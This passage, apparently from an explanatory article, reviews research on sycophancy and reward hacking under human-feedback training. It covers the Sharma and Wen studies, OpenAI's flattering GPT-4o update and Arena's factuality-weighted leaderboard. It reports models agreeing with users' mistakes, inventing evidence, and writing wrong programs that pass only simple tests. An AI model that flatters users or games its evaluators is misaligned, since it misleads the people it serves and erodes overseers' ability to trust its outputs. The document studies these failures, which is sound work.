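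Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 gave increasingly biased feedback on users' work and repeated users' mistakes more often. But when the reward model was used to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the chosen answers repeated users' mistakes and adopted their wrong answers less often. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so raters' choices can't be the only source.

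Sharma and colleagues also tried a simple correction. Before the reward model scored a conversation, they added an exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers. Answers picked this way were consistently less sycophantic than those picked with the ordinary version, but still much more sycophantic than those picked by an ideal judge that always prefers the truth. On the hardest misconceptions, a model told to be sycophantic gave sycophantic answers about 75% of the time when Claude 2's reward model picked the best of 4,096, and 25% when the ideal judge did. The ideal judge's 25% presumably came from prompts for which none of the model's answers were truthful.

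Later work suggests that raters favour agreement less strongly and less consistently than the word "sycophancy" implies. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) analysed votes from Arena and two other datasets using a grader that accounts for whether the user's claim is valid. The preferred answers were only somewhat more validating on average, many pairs showed no difference, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. A reward that penalised all agreement would therefore also teach a model to contradict users who are right.

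### Wrong answers that become more convincing

A checker can look for length, confidence and agreement. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) instead measured whether people could still tell right answers from wrong ones after the model was trained. It used two tasks with known answers. In one, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program.

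For the questions, they trained one model with a reward learned from Arena votes and another with a reward learned from people who had judged similar arguments without a time limit. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. Their evaluators tended to test programs with a couple of simple cases, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for the problem.

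Thirty-five people hired through Upwork judged the answers to questions, with three minutes for each, and ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. They earned more for correct judgements and didn't know which model was which. The table shows how often they approved wrong answers, counting only items that the model got wrong both before and after training, and how often they misjudged any answer, right or wrong.

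| Task and training reward | Approval of all answers | Wrong answers approved | All judgements wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Questions, untimed judgements | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness barely changed. A developer who looked only at approval would have concluded that training had improved the models. In the second row, people were wrong more often than if they had flipped a coin, because the arguments led them to the wrong answer.

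The trained models' arguments were more consistent and cited evidence that looked better, though some of it was invented. The earlier model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which revealed the error. The trained model's programs had fewer helper functions and a more complicated structure, so evaluators relied on testing them instead of reading them. Some incorrect programs passed every test an evaluator wrote. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, up from 540), so they weren't trying less hard.

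The three-minute limit probably matters a great deal for the questions. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around 15 minutes to read, so the evaluators had to rely heavily on the model's argument. Wen and colleagues took the limit from earlier studies, and they point out that crowdsourced raters often spend very little time on a judgement, perhaps a minute. The experiment covers only two tasks and only models with seven billion parameters. Still, most individual evaluators did worse after training (71% to 90% of them, depending on the setting), so the result isn't due to a few gullible people.

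The cause appears to be the reward rather than reinforcement learning itself. When the team rewarded models for true correctness instead, the models were correct more often, and their remaining errors misled people far less often.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI published two accounts of the flattering version of GPT-4o. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. The first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

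According to the second account, the update combined several changes, including the reward from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, fresher data and better use of ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations. Each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI says the clicks are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but can favour agreeable answers. It published no experiment that separates the effects of the changes, so outsiders can't tell how much the clicks contributed.

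Several checks before the launch failed to catch the sycophancy. The automatic evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. The A/B test relied partly on thumbs-up clicks, the same kind of approval that the new reward had trained the model to win, so it was poorly suited to revealing that this approval was the problem. Some expert testers felt that something was off, but they were mostly concerned about tone and style and didn't name sycophancy.

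Two days after the rollout finished, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. The next day it began a full return to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some updates early and announce even small changes. In training, it planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when people come to regret advice they once liked, but users may stay satisfied with flattery for a long time.

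The promise to act on experts' doubts most directly addresses the decision to launch, because OpenAI had been warned and launched anyway. But testers will often feel vaguely uneasy about a new model, and a company that stopped every such launch would also stop good ones. A specific test for sycophancy makes it easier to decide whether to launch, but such a test only helps with a fault the company already knows about.

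### Adding facts to the votes

In July 2026 Arena launched a ranking that combines its users' votes with the accuracy of the answers. The adjustment is off by default. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) defines a claim as factual if credible online sources verify it. Arena labelled more than two million claims, including 1.3 million from about 130,000 comparisons of text answers. A program presumably did most of the labelling, and its mistakes also affect the ranking.

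The labels produce "factuality battles", which Arena combines with the ordinary votes in one Bradley-Terry fit. Factuality has a weight of 25% by default, and Arena says that this makes it practically impossible for an unfactual model to come first. If the weight works like a quarter of the votes, a model that lost every factuality battle against a rival would need two thirds of the ordinary votes just to draw level:

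0.75 × 2/3 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.5

That is a lead of 120 points, far more than usually separates the top models, so Arena's claim is plausible for very inaccurate models. But a model that loses 55% of the factuality battles can make up for it by winning just under 52% of the ordinary votes.

This correction adds information that voters lacked, whereas a style adjustment discounts something they liked. It can't correct for answers that mislead without stating anything false, or for most flattery, which rarely contains a claim to check. It also changes only the ranking and not the votes, so a developer who trains a reward model on those votes still trains it on the voters' errors.

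### More time, better tools and automatic checks

Giving raters more time should help, but it may not be enough. The correct answers in Wen and colleagues' reading task came from groups of people with no time limit. Yet one of the two question-answering models learned from untimed judgements, and it misled the evaluators about as much as the one trained on Arena votes. Better labels improve the reward model, but a policy in training can still find arguments that the reward model overrates. The raters who test the finished model also need enough time.

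Tools also help raters only if they catch the errors the trained model makes. The programming evaluators could run the code and write their own tests, but the model's wrong programs often passed those tests. Researchers have tried having language models write critiques or test cases for raters, but according to Wen and colleagues, few have tested this on errors that are hard to spot. Wen and colleagues also trained a detector on the model's internal activity. It did little better than guessing, although a similar method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

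Replacing raters with LLM judges saves time but introduces different errors. Arena reports that these judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do. If a developer uses such a judge to train a model from the same family, the model may be rewarded partly for sounding like the judge.

Experts are too expensive to label everything, so a developer might use them only for comparisons that a confident or unusually long answer wins. Even a small sample checked by experts can show whether approval and correctness are starting to diverge, which the approval rate alone can't show.

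Automatic checks can replace raters for some tasks, but they have to be thorough. The programming problems had about 34 tests each on average, and Wen and colleagues' misleading model had trained on only the two simplest. When the reward required a program to pass every test, training produced more correct programs. Essays and personal advice have no such tests, and a developer who checks only what a program can verify may train the model to neglect the rest.
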